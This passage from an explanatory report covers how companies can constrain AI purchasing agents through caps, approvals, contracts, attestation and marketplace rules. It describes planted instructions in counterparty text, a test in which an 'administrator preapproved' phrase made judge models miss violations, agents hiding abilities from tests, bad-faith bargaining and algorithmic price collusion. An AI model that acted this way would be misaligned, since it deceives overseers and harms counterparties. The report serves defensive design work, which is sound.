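**Allowlists.** Reid and colleagues advise organizations to restrict their agents' tools and actions so that the agents cannot cause serious harm, even collectively. A could limit its agent to suppliers that its buyers have approved and tools that they have reviewed. The agent then can't use a cheaper supplier outside the list, and someone has to maintain the list. An approved supplier can also have an intruder in its systems. Firms seem willing to accept the restriction for now. Reid and colleagues found it unclear what practical uses there are for highly autonomous agents that deal with outsiders.

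**Caps on spending and action rates.** A spending cap contains the damage from an outdated limit, a misunderstood word or a planted instruction, even if A doesn't know which one caused it. A needs only a count of its own commitments, covering all its agents and including offers still awaiting an answer. Reid and colleagues also recommend hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how often it calls tools and how many resources it uses in total. They compare these limits to the circuit breakers in financial markets and acknowledge that the right thresholds are hard to choose. An agent comparing offers from thirty suppliers may make as many calls as one stuck in a loop, so a threshold low enough to stop the loop would also interrupt the comparison.

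A can require its agent to **treat a counterparty's messages as data**. The agent may use B's messages and C's price reports as information, but must not follow instructions in them. A can apply this policy by filtering incoming text. Reid and colleagues suggest removing or isolating anything in a tool's output that looks like an instruction, and logging the responses.

Filters that rely on a model's judgment are easy to mislead. Ray tested 11 judge models by adding a short phrase to the text they assessed, claiming that an administrator had preapproved the action. With the judges' thresholds unchanged, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. Ray also gave judges pairs of cases with the same tool call and the same instruction, except that the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge with 7 billion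 parameters (a measure of a model's size) rated the unauthorized version as riskier in about 97 percent of pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56 percent, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

Extracting fixed fields from B's messages protects A better than filtering the messages. A's software can copy the price, quantity and delivery date into these fields and give only the fields to the part of the agent that can place orders. Some offers do not fit. If B proposes to ship half the servers now and half in March, the software must either drop the proposal or pass it to a person. This measure also does not protect A against false data, such as a wrong price.

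**Checking authority at the moment of commitment.** A's enforcement point, rather than the agent, should look up the spending limit just before an acceptance goes out and reserve the money in the same step. Otherwise two of A's agents could each check a $10,000 limit and then each accept an $8,000 offer. The check adds a lookup to every commitment, and the agent cannot buy anything while the permission system is down.

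A's manager could still lower the limit after A accepts the order and before B records it. A can prevent this by barring the manager from lowering the limit below the reserved amount until B confirms or rejects the order. The order is then always within the limit when it becomes binding, but the manager's correction comes too late to stop it, which defeats part of the purpose. If B never replies, A must either keep the money reserved indefinitely or release it and risk a late confirmation. An expiry date on the acceptance would solve this only if B honored it.

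**Human approval of irreversible acts.** A purchase may involve hundreds of price lookups but only one acceptance, so A can ask for approval once, just before the step it can't take back. Fixed software should trigger the request. In Hong and colleagues' airline example, the software requires confirmation before it cancels a ticket instead of leaving the model to decide whether to ask. The person approving should also see the outgoing message and the current limit, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake.

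Approval makes the purchase wait until someone answers, and an offer may lapse overnight. It also uses up attention, and Doshi and colleagues warn that people who get too many prompts start approving them out of habit. They cite earlier research on security fatigue but did not measure the effect for agents. The warning is plausible and supports limiting approval to a few acts, such as accepting an offer, paying, or sending confidential data.

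### Splitting a joint constraint into local ones

Each of these measures protects the company that adopts it. Several companies can sometimes use the same kind of measure to enforce a joint constraint, by dividing the constraint into parts that each company can enforce alone.

Suppose ten companies have agents that buy the same memory module, and sellers can supply 100 units a day. If the agents order more than that, stocks run out and everyone's deliveries are late. The limit of 100 is a joint constraint because no company has access to the others' orders. The companies can replace it with a local cap of 10 units each. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten companies' daily orders, and each is at most 10, then

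*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₀ ≤ 100.

Each enforcement point counts only its own company's orders, so the companies do not need to exchange messages while their agents are trading. A broken connection therefore cannot cause a violation. Schneider recommends a similar arrangement for distributed systems, in which each computer enforces the rules that concern only its own events. Enforcing such a rule requires trusting only one computer.

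The cap can block harmless orders when demand is uneven. If one company wants 40 units and the other nine want 3 each, total demand is 67, which is within the supply. But the cap holds the large buyer to 10, so the ten companies order only 37 units. The large buyer goes without 30 units it wanted, while 63 remain available. Schneider notes that a stricter rule always enforces the looser one, and that even a rule forbidding everything is perfectly safe. But a stricter rule may also forbid harmless behavior.

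Unequal shares would solve this case. A cap of 40 for the large buyer and 6 for each of the others adds up to 94 and covers all the demand. But whoever sets those shares needs to know the demand in advance. If demand changes from day to day, the companies have to renegotiate or lend one another unused units, which again requires messages and a way to confirm that a lender has reduced its own orders.

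Even the simple version requires a prior agreement. Someone has to propose the shares, and all ten companies have to accept them, although the large buyer has a clear reason to object. Each cap must also apply to a whole company, since a company with five agents capped at 10 each could order 50. Every company must then leave its own cap in place. The companies cannot inspect one another's caps and might notice a breach only when deliveries start to run late.

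The scheme also fails if a company outside it joins the market. Suppose all ten members order their full 10 units, for a total of 100, and an eleventh company that doesn't know about the scheme or ignores it orders 20. The total is now 120, although every member has kept to its cap. The members could cut their caps to 8 each, but they would first have to find out about the newcomer and agree on the change, and the newcomer could then order more. They can't block its orders, which don't pass through any of their enforcement points. A marketplace that handled every order could refuse the excess.

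Limits on a total are the easiest joint constraints to divide. The requirement that A and B record the same terms is harder to divide. The two companies could agree on a standard contract that defines "authorized" and "deadline", and each could then check its own record against the contract. Each company could run this check alone, but neither could introduce it without the other.

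## Can agents check each other's safety promises when they first meet?

Companies A and B can enforce a joint constraint if each promises to do its part and can check the other's promise. Engineers have a formal method for fitting such promises together. Makers of farm machinery use a simpler check when a tractor first connects to another brand's baler. Both methods suit software that follows fixed rules, but neither gives much assurance about what a language model will do.

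### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. If the assumption is false, the guarantee does not apply. The theory developed around embedded systems, the computers built into machines. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) covers it at book length.

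*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) defines assumptions and guarantees as sets of behaviors, where a behavior is one possible history of the system. A component meets its contract if, in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption, only guaranteed behaviors can occur.

When two components work together, each is part of the other's surroundings. The example in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) is a car, where the gearbox belongs to the motor's surroundings and the motor to the gearbox's. Companies A and B therefore fit together if

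Guarantee(A) ⊆ Assumption(B) and Guarantee(B) ⊆ Assumption(A).

The sign ⊆ means that the right side allows every behavior the left side allows, so each company promises at least as much as the other relies on. A's guarantee that its approvals last ten minutes is enough if B assumes at least five minutes, but not if B assumes an hour.

Some contracts can never work together. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls components incompatible if every possible environment violates at least one of their assumptions. For example, B's terms might assume the buyer pays before shipment, while A's assume the seller ships before payment.

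Contracts also help a company decide whether one counterparty can replace another. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) defines one contract as refining another if it "assumes less and guarantees more". Any component that satisfies the first contract then also satisfies the second. Suppose A has analyzed its purchases from B and then meets a new seller, Company D. If D's contract refines B's, A can reuse the analysis. If D promises everything B does but needs approvals that last an hour, it assumes more, and A has to analyze the purchase again.

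### Promises that depend on each other

Two contracts can satisfy the condition above and still achieve nothing. Suppose A guarantees to pay if B ships the servers, and B guarantees to ship them if A pays. Each guarantee matches the other's assumption. But if neither company acts, both assumptions are false, so both have kept their contracts even though A hasn't paid and B hasn't shipped.

The formula for combining contracts in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes the gap visible. It treats each guarantee as applying only while its assumption holds. The combined contract is then

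- Joint guarantee = Guarantee(A) ∩ Guarantee(B)
- Joint assumption = (Assumption(A) ∩ Assumption(B)) ∪ (all behaviors outside the joint guarantee)

The sign ∩ means "in both sets" and ∪ means "in either set". In effect, the outside world has to meet only the assumptions that the two guarantees don't already secure. In the example, the remaining assumption is that something outside the two companies will get one of them to move.

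The simplest remedy is for one agent to make an unconditional promise. If A keeps its guarantee whenever B does a certain thing, and B always does that thing, the pair is safe. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that this rule treats the two components differently and does not support circular reasoning.

Ordering the promises step by step can also remove the circular dependence between them. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) requires that if one component has been able to keep its guarantee so far, the other's assumption can still hold through the next step. Each component can then commit to its next step without assuming anything about what its partner does in that step. If both begin safely, and keeping their promises up to one step ensures that both keep them at the next,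 neither ever breaks its promises.

Like a monitor, this method can enforce a rule that something never happens, but not a rule that B eventually ships. In a plain exchange of money for goods, one company still has to go first.

### A contract for the hardware purchase

A and B can more easily divide the constraint that an order may become binding only if A's current limit covers it. A's permission system could sign an approval for each order, and B's order system could refuse any order without one.

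| Company | Guarantees | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its permission system signs an approval only if the unreserved part of the current limit covers the order, and then reserves the money for at least eleven minutes | B's order system records no order without a valid approval |
| B | Its order system records an order only if it comes with an unused approval that is less than ten minutes old and lists the same price and terms | A's permission system reserves the money behind every approval it signs |

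Every order that B records then has a recent approval, and A is still holding the money for it. The extra minute allows for small differences between the companies' clocks. Neither guarantee depends on the other, so the reasoning isn't circular. The two companies still assume that their clocks roughly agree and that nobody has stolen A's signing key.

Under the contract, the $15,000 order from Thursday could not have gone through. A's agent could still have written "we accept", and B's agent could still have believed it, but A's permission system would not have signed an approval above $10,000. The contract also solves most of the expiry problem that A could not solve alone, because B now promises to honor the expiry date. If B's confirmation gets lost, A still has to keep the money reserved until B's system reports whether it used the approval, but that answer can't change after ten minutes.

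The approval also reduces the risk of mismatched terms, because both companies record the same document, but they still need shared definitions of words such as "deadline". Two agents meeting for the first time could compare contracts in seconds only if someone had already written those definitions.

### Certificates with conditions

Farm machinery raises a similar problem. A farmer may connect a tractor from one maker to a baler, a display and a sensor from others, and there are too many combinations for the makers to analyze each one. Daniel Schneider (not the Schneider who studied monitors) and Mario Trapp of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, for machines connected this way. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) credits the underlying idea to John Rushby, who proposed doing part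 of a system's certification while it runs, once the information missing at design time is available. Schneider and Trapp later showed how to write such certificates and turn them into models that machines can evaluate.

*WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) describes how a machine is certified before it meets others. The maker analyzes the machine and writes an argument that it is safe. Safety experts, an independent organization or an authorized body then check the argument by hand and issue the certificate. Unlike an ordinary certificate, it contains several possible guarantees, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands, which are safety guarantees that other machines must provide. Others are runtime evidence, which is any check that gives a yes-or-no answer during operation, such as a temperature reading.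 Runtime evidence is necessary because a combination of safe components is not automatically safe.

When the machines connect, they exchange certificates in a form that software can read. The evaluation starts with machines that depend on no others. Their guarantees go to the machines that need them, which work out their own guarantees and pass those on, until the result reaches the application in charge. Each guarantee is a small logical formula, for example:

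full automation = (tractor guarantees safe acceleration) AND (sensor guarantees its readings)

In the published case, a round baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. One hazard is that the tractor accelerates or turns when it shouldn't. The baler's maker handles causes inside the baler in the usual way and turns causes in the tractor or sensors into conditions.

The maker then defines three levels of guarantee. The highest allows full automation everywhere. The middle level allows it only in certain areas, such as remote fields, where a runaway tractor is less likely to hit someone than near houses. The lowest is always available because it has no outside conditions, but it doesn't let the baler steer the tractor or start it moving. If the tractor can't meet any of the demands, the farmer can still bale hay but has to do the driving.

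The baler is a worked engineering example, not a field trial, so it doesn't show how many accidents the method prevents. Schneider, Reich and colleagues write in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) that they have investigated and applied ConSerts for more than ten years.

They also point out that one system has to direct the others and take responsibility for safety while the machines cooperate, because a machine that contributes one function has no view of the whole application. In the baler case, they assume the makers have agreed that whoever makes the application has this role. Company A's buying agent and Company B's selling agent have no such director. A could take responsibility for the spending limit and B for the stock, but nobody would be responsible for a loss that neither had listed.

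### A check already in use

The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF) runs a simpler check for the same kind of machine, described in its *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*. A maker submits its tractor or implement to a conformance test. If the product passes, AEF supplies a digital certificate, which the maker builds into the machine. When a tractor and an implement first connect, they check that their certificates are valid and, if so, exchange a shared key. They check the key again whenever the farmer starts that combination, and the implement can control the tractor only if the check succeeds.

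AEF's certificate shows that a machine passed a compatibility test and carries AEF's recognition. Unlike a ConSert, it doesn't offer different guarantees for a remote field and a farmyard. AEF limits its role to providing the framework. The manufacturers alone are responsible for the safety of their products, and AEF does not take responsibility for the tractor and baler as a pair.

The scheme shows that competitors can set up such a check. Precision Farming Dealer, a trade publication, reported that five manufacturers had passed the test after its release in December 2019. AEF also supervises the testers. Under an audit certificate that AEF (2025) issued to a German test laboratory, the laboratory is responsible for its technical results, and AEF can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Still, the machines can rely on one another only because their makers first joined the same organization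 and pay for its certificates.

### Promises about a language model

Agents can usually take more time for these checks than physical machines can. Two cars approaching a crossroads can't pause while their computers compare certificates, but A's agent can wait several seconds, or a day, before it begins to negotiate. However, it is harder to write safety conditions for agents because they can cooperate in so many ways. A tractor and a baler work together in a few known ways that engineers can analyze in advance. Agents that bargain in ordinary language may agree on almost anything, including forms of cooperation that the conditions don't cover because nobody foresaw them. The method therefore works best for narrow, repetitive dealings, such as placing an order in a standard format.

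The language model itself is another difficulty. Schneider and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot get strong evidence that a machine-learning component will always work as intended. Engineers can gather indications from tests and from methods that explain a model's outputs, but they have no complete specification to check the model against. Schneider and colleagues therefore make other parts of the system responsible for safety, such as a simple supervisor that engineers can verify in the traditional way. The learned component should work well enough that the supervisor rarely has to act, but the safety argument doesn't depend on this.

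Company B can promise that its order system rejects any order without a valid approval, because the system is a short program with fixed rules that an auditor can read and test. Whether B's agent misunderstands a buyer depends on the choices of a language model, so B can't honestly promise that this never happens and can at most give a rate of misunderstandings.

Even a good rate declines over a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a purchase takes ten steps. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the whole purchase goes right is

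0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

About one purchase in ten would contain an error. Over a hundred steps, the chance of getting everything right falls to about 37 percent.

Errors are probably not independent when the same model performs every step, but this can't make a chain of steps much less reliable than the independent result. In the worst case, where the errors never overlapped, 90 percent of purchases would still go right, which is close to that result. If the errors all fell in the same purchases, 99 percent would go right.

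Using agents to check each other is risky because they may make the same mistakes. Suppose A's and B's agents both review every order, and each misses 1 percent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1 bad order in 10,000. If they run on the same model and miss the same orders, both miss 1 in 100, and the second review adds nothing. Agents on different models also share some mistakes, so their rate is probably somewhere in between.

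A measured rate also applies only to the cases in the test. A hostile counterparty can search for an unusual message that makes the model fail and then send it every time. If many companies run the same model, the same message may work on all of them.

### Identity and delegated authority

When B's agent first contacts A, it can present evidence such as a signature. A signature alone proves only that the sender holds a particular key. If a trusted issuer has tied that key to Company B, A also knows whom to hold responsible, but not how the agent will behave.

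Without such a tie, the signature provides little assurance. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent could break an agreement and return under a new identity. It could also register many identities that vouch for one another, making it appear to have many satisfied customers. On Moltbook, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human principals, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

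Identity also doesn't establish what an agent may do. For that, the agent needs a signed delegation from its principal. A's manager might authorize the purchasing agent to spend up to $10,000 on servers this week. The purchasing agent might then authorize a helper to spend up to $4,000 on memory modules today. No delegation may be broader than the one before it, and B can check the signatures and limits along the whole chain. If the helper's delegation allows $12,000, the chain is invalid even if every signature is genuine.

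This proves that A's manager granted the authority and that nobody enlarged it as it was passed down, but not that the manager wants the order. An agent that has misread a price report or followed planted instructions can still act within its limits.

Narrowing each delegation doesn't limit their total either. Two helpers with limits of $6,000 and $7,000 could together exceed the $10,000 limit, and a seller who deals with only one of them can't detect this. The approval in the purchase contract avoids the problem because A's permission system counts all its reservations in one place.

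### Revoking authority

A delegation that is valid when issued may later be withdrawn. Reid and colleagues explain that a withdrawal can't be announced reliably unless a central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check the credential. Existing decentralized systems avoid this problem by making credentials expire quickly, so agents must renew them often. This works better for short tasks than for agents that run for weeks.

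The expiry time sets how long an outdated credential can do harm. With credentials that last a day, A's agent could spend under the old limit for up to 24 hours after the manager changes it. Credentials that last ten minutes cut this to ten minutes, but an agent that needs a valid credential throughout a three-day negotiation has to renew it 432 times. If the system that issues credentials goes down, the agent will soon be without a valid one.

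A can combine the two by giving its agent a day-long credential for asking questions and comparing offers, and having it request a ten-minute approval only when it is ready to buy. An outdated credential would then let the agent talk under the wrong limit but not buy anything.

When B finds no record of a revocation, it learns only that nobody had reported a problem by the time it checked. An intruder may have copied the key an hour earlier. Revocation also doesn't undo orders that B has already recorded.

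### Certification and attestation

A third party can examine what A cannot see. An auditor might read the code of B's order system, try to submit orders without approvals, and sign a statement that the system rejected them. The statement's value depends on the auditor's competence and independence, and on whether B still runs the version the auditor examined. For this last reason, AEF's process requires a second certification with the final software. For an agent, the version would have to include the model, its instructions and its tools, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does.

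Automated audits of a model's reasoning are much less reliable. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which programs, language models and human experts vote on separate pieces of a model's reasoning, with more weight given to those who have staked more money. It reports 72.4 percent accuracy, 4 to 18 percent better than the alternatives tested. An auditor that is wrong more than a quarter of the time would be a poor basis for trusting an agent with money. The paper also cites research in which language models acting as judges favored the outputs of their own model family, so an auditor that shares a model with the agent is a weaker check.

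Hardware can help verify which version of an agent is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys trusted computers, which include special processor areas that protect a program from interference. Such a computer can issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input, a process called attestation. Forging the certificate is practically impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

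Certification and attestation complement each other. The auditor reads the order system and publishes a fingerprint of its code. For each order, the hardware attests that a program with that fingerprint processed it. A learns, without seeing the code, that B is still running the audited program, and B doesn't have to reveal its prices or stock.

Attestation does not prove that the program is correct. If the audited code has a flaw, the hardware still attests that the code ran. Attestation also does not prove that the program's input data is true. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can show that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. B might also have a way to record orders outside the protected program, so A would need the auditor to confirm that there is none.

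Attesting the language model gives A less assurance. It can show A which model B's agent used and which instructions it had, and therefore whether earlier test results apply to that agent, but not what the agent will do next. Allen and colleagues argue that defenses inside AI models will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that verified execution can give assurances that such defenses cannot. They research cryptography and blockchains, so they have reason to favor these tools, but their argument is consistent with what Schneider's group concluded about machine learning in vehicles.

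### Tests, and agents that hide what they can do

Test results are the only direct evidence about a model's choices, and they require many trials. Suppose B's agent completes 299 independent test purchases without breaking a rule. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would pass that many with a probability of

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

A can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. To claim with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, A needs 2,995 purchases without a failure. A won't run that many tests for every stranger that offers it servers, so somebody would have to run them beforehand and attach the results to an attested version.

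The numbers are reliable only if the tests resemble real purchases and the agent behaves the same way in both. Reid and colleagues doubt both conditions. Even an honest agent's test results go out of date as the market changes. In their example, a booking agent passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents, but six months later it competes with dozens for scarce slots.

A dishonest counterparty can do more harm by hiding an ability during the tests and using it afterward. One example proves that an agent can do something, such as exploit a flaw in a buyer's software, but to prove that it can't, the tester would have to try everything against an opponent trying to avoid detection. More tests don't solve this, because the agent may be able to tell a test from a real sale.

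This is a strong objection to any contract that relies on tests of what B's agent cannot do, but the approval contract doesn't rely on them. Even if B's agent is far more capable than its tests suggested, it can't produce A's signature or make an audited order system accept an order without one, unless it can steal the key or alter the system. Reid and colleagues recommend that when a company can't verify claims about a counterparty's intentions and abilities, it should test its own deployment against a capable and hostile one. A can do this before it meets any counterparty. It can build a hostile seller that forges approvals, reuses old ones, changes the terms after approval and hides instructions in its offers, and see which attacks its software stops.

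The contract covers only actions that pass through the order system. If B's agent has concealed a talent for persuasion, it might convince A's agent to pay $9,900 for servers worth $7,000. A's permission system would approve the price because it is within A's spending cap. The cap limits the loss, and a comparison with other sellers might reveal the overpayment, but no certificate that B could show at the first meeting would rule it out.

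B could also break its promise, ship the servers without an approval and send a bill. A would then have good evidence that it never approved the order, but that evidence would help A only if someone with power over B were willing to look at it.

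## What can a marketplace, payment network or consortium enforce on its members?

If B ships servers that A never approved and then sends a bill, A's evidence is of little use unless someone with power over B will look at it. The operator of a shared framework, such as an online marketplace that both companies have joined, can fill that role. A marketplace operator decides who may trade there, so it can reject a message, hold an order or suspend B's agent. It also sees every member's traffic, whereas A sees only its own. In STAMP's terms, the operator is a controller above both companies, with control actions to issue and feedback to act on.

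B puts up with this because it wants the marketplace's customers. The operator's power therefore depends on how much a member values access. Suspension is a serious threat to a seller that does most of its business there, but a minor one to a seller that could sell as easily elsewhere.

Members can also write the rules together. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, in which 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

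### Promises and machinery

Reid and colleagues divide a shared framework into an agreement layer, which contains the members' promises to one another, and an infrastructure layer, which contains the technical systems their agents use. A member can break a promise and be held accountable later, but the infrastructure can often stop a forbidden action before it takes effect.

The agreement can define terms such as "authorized" for every member, so A doesn't have to negotiate definitions with each supplier. It can also set rules of conduct, for example that agents may not invent a rival offer. Such a rule binds the company, but the agent chooses its words while bargaining, so a company can sincerely promise fair dealing and still field an agent that misleads people. Reid and colleagues cite simulated trades in which agents bargained in bad faith. The rule at least settles in advance who is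 responsible when this happens.

Members can also promise to test their agents together. The operator could lower A's limit halfway through a practice negotiation, or deliberately compromise one agent and see whether the others spread its instructions. Reid and colleagues consider such tests essential because testing agents one at a time can't show how an attack spreads. They also say that the methods for testing independent companies' agents together are still being researched. Companies may be reluctant to take part too, since a realistic test would show competitors how their agents bargain.

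The agreement can require members to report incidents so that others can check their own systems for the same planted text or faulty tool. It can also name an arbitrator and specify which evidence counts and how long a buyer has to cancel. Without an agreed interpretation of the terms, A and B could each claim that their own agent had acted correctly. Arbitration takes weeks or months, so it mostly compensates for losses that have already happened.

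The operator first ties each agent's identity to a member company. Message formats let software reject incomplete orders. Combining members' logs is harder. Reid and colleagues propose that each member sign the record of its own agents' actions and that a shared identity system join these records. The log must also make tampering evident, commonly by including in each entry a short fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link.

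If A's signed record shows an acceptance at $15,000 and B's shows one at $18,000, the operator can see at once that the records differ and where to look. The signatures prove only that each company committed itself to its version, not that either version is true.

The table shows what the main measures do in the three loss scenarios.

| Measure | The limit changes | A word has two meanings | C's report contains planted instructions |
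|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | No effect | Prevent the mistake for defined words | No effect |
| Joint testing | May expose the missing check | May expose the mismatch | May show that agents pass the text on |
| Incident reporting | Warns members with similar permission systems | Prompts a new definition | Warns everyone who uses C's tool |
| Dispute resolution | May cancel the order or compensate A | Supplies one binding reading | Decides who pays |
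| Fixed order format | No effect unless it requires an approval | Separates offers from conversation | Leaves less room for hidden text |
| Signed, joined logs | Show when A's agent last checked | Show what each side recorded | Show how the text traveled |
| Clearance period | Gives A time to stop the order | Gives both sides time to compare terms | May stop a resulting order, but not a leak |

### The hardware purchase inside a marketplace

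A clearance period is a delay between when an order is accepted and when it becomes binding. On Thursday A's agent accepts B's offer of $15,000. The marketplace holds the order for 24 hours and sends the order's terms to A's permission system, which finds that the limit is now $10,000 and cancels the order. B has lost a day but shipped nothing. The marketplace can set a longer period than the one hour in B's own system, and it can require members to send the confirmation to software that checks it.

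The delay lets A reserve stock with five sellers and then cancel four of the orders. If the marketplace charges for cancellations to prevent this, A also pays the fee when its agent makes an honest mistake. The approval contract between A and B avoids the delay, but two strangers would have to negotiate it first. A marketplace can make such a contract a condition of membership and reject any order without a signed approval.

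A marketplace can handle the two meanings of "authorized" by separating conversation from commitments. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that does this. A seller's agent sends an order proposal listing items, quantities and prices. The buyer's agent accepts by sending a payment that names the proposal's ID, so calling a purchase "authorized" in conversation cannot create an order.

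Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before they commit. Software can then compare the two statements. If the format asks for an arrival date, the comparison catches that B recorded the 30th as a shipping date. It does not catch a mistake that both agents make, such as believing that a memory module fits a server when it doesn't.

The operator can address planted instructions with taint tracing, in which the infrastructure labels each piece of text with its origin and keeps the label attached as the text moves between agents. B's agent would then receive A's message with one passage marked as coming from C, and B's software could keep that passage away from the part of the agent that acts. This supplies the link missing from both companies' drawings. Once C finds the planted text, the operator can also trace who received it.

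Labels work well when agents copy text but less well when they rewrite it. If A's agent summarizes C's report in its own words, a cautious system must label the whole summary as C's. After several days of bargaining, almost every message might carry such a label, which would then be of little use to B's software. If C is not a member, the text may enter the marketplace with no label except A's.

None of these measures stops A's agent from overpaying within its spending limit. A marketplace could show A the prices of recent sales, but most sellers would not want it to advise buyers on price.

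### When the members use up a shared resource

Two companies can settle a bad purchase between them, but some joint constraints involve everyone in the marketplace. The ten buyers described earlier can agree to share out 100 memory modules a day, but the agreement works only while every buyer keeps to its share and no outsider arrives.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested how language-model agents manage a shared resource with nobody to enforce a limit. In the fishing version of their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If *S* is the stock and *H* the total catch, next month's stock is

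min(100, 2(*S* − *H*)).

From a full lake the group can take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After the next catch 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons and empty the lake. A small excess is therefore enough to empty it, and the catch looks normal until shortly before that happens.

A run counted as a success if the resource lasted 12 months. Each model ran five times in each of three settings: the lake, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in eight of its 15 runs (53.3 percent). Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never succeeded.

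Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by about a fifth more than agents that could. Adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much the group could take without shrinking next month's stock lengthened survival by four months on average. That sentence improved the agents' process model, since they no longer had to work out the safe total themselves. A framework that measures the resource can supply that total.

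Piatti and colleagues gave a group of four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into cooperation, then added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In some runs the other agents talked the newcomer into restraint, but they had no other way to control it. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint tends to fail because a company that tells its agents to hold back loses out to companies that don't.

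If the lake's operator enforces a quota that keeps the total catch *H* at or below half the current stock *S*, then 2(*S* − *H*) ≥ *S*, so the stock cannot shrink. With five agents, each may take a tenth of the current stock. The quota works whether or not the agents understand it. However, the operator must measure the stock and handle every catch, which is easy for a pool of computing credits and much harder for a river.

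Elinor Ostrom showed that people can also sustain a commons themselves. Reid and colleagues mention three conditions from this literature: monitoring, enforceable quotas, and sanctions that start mild and get harsher. Ostrom's list also included clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing the rules, cheap ways to settle disputes, and outside authorities that respect the users' right to organize. For large systems, she added smaller organizations nested inside larger ones.

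Most of these conditions apply to agents. A mild first sanction suits an agent that exceeded its quota because it misread a number, and the operator can slow it down before considering expulsion. GovSim tested the membership condition by adding a newcomer, and a marketplace meets that condition by controlling admission.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write their own enforceable rules. In this version of the fishery, each of five agents needs seven units of fish per round and starves if its savings run out. After each round, the agents can propose laws as short computer programs. Software tests each law, the agents vote, and an approved law runs automatically in every later round. Eight models, most released well after those in the original study, each played five runs under every condition.

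When fish were plentiful, the group lasted 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5 percent of runs without lawmaking and 75 percent of runs with it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.035) but not after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (*p* = 0.211).

In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. A quota can still save the fish, but 28 units feed only four agents, so one goes hungry. Lawmaking barely helped here, with one success in 40 runs, compared with none without it. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, then voted them down. Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote raised success to 15 percent, but the gain was not statistically reliable. A shared reserve of 100 units at the start raised success to 27.5 percent, and almost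 all of those groups kept all five members.

Rehm also had language models in a game about starvation vote on two versions of a law for removing an agent. Only 8 percent of votes were in favor when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, compared with 55 percent when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. This is weak evidence about how boards of directors would vote. Even so, a consortium that may have to suspend a member would be wise to adopt the rule before anyone has broken it, and a common fund may reduce how often it has to decide on a suspension.

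Quotas limit how much agents use, but agents can also cause harm by all acting at once. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch to the same provider after a small price cut. The provider raises its price, and they all leave for the next one. Algorithmic trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly erased about $1 trillion from the value of American shares. A marketplace can impose a delay between an agent's decision and its effect, which gives people time to react. It can also slow or stop trading automatically when switching or consumption passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues want thresholds that protect a shared resource to be kept secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

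### When sellers' agents keep prices high

Members suffer when they exhaust a shared resource, so they have a reason to accept quotas. But when members collude, they gain and their customers lose, so the companies that can see collusion best have the least reason to report it.

Sellers can collude without an agreement or even a conversation. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $80 that day, but its competitor then matches the cut, and both earn $30 a day while the price war lasts. The undercutter gains $30 once and loses $20 on each day of the price war, so two days of it leave the undercutter worse off. Each seller can work this out alone and keep its price high.

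Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and coauthors of German filling stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three sellers competed, profit margins rose by roughly 36 percent, although the algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. The algorithms were not language models, but they set real prices for real customers, which no experiment with language models has yet matched.

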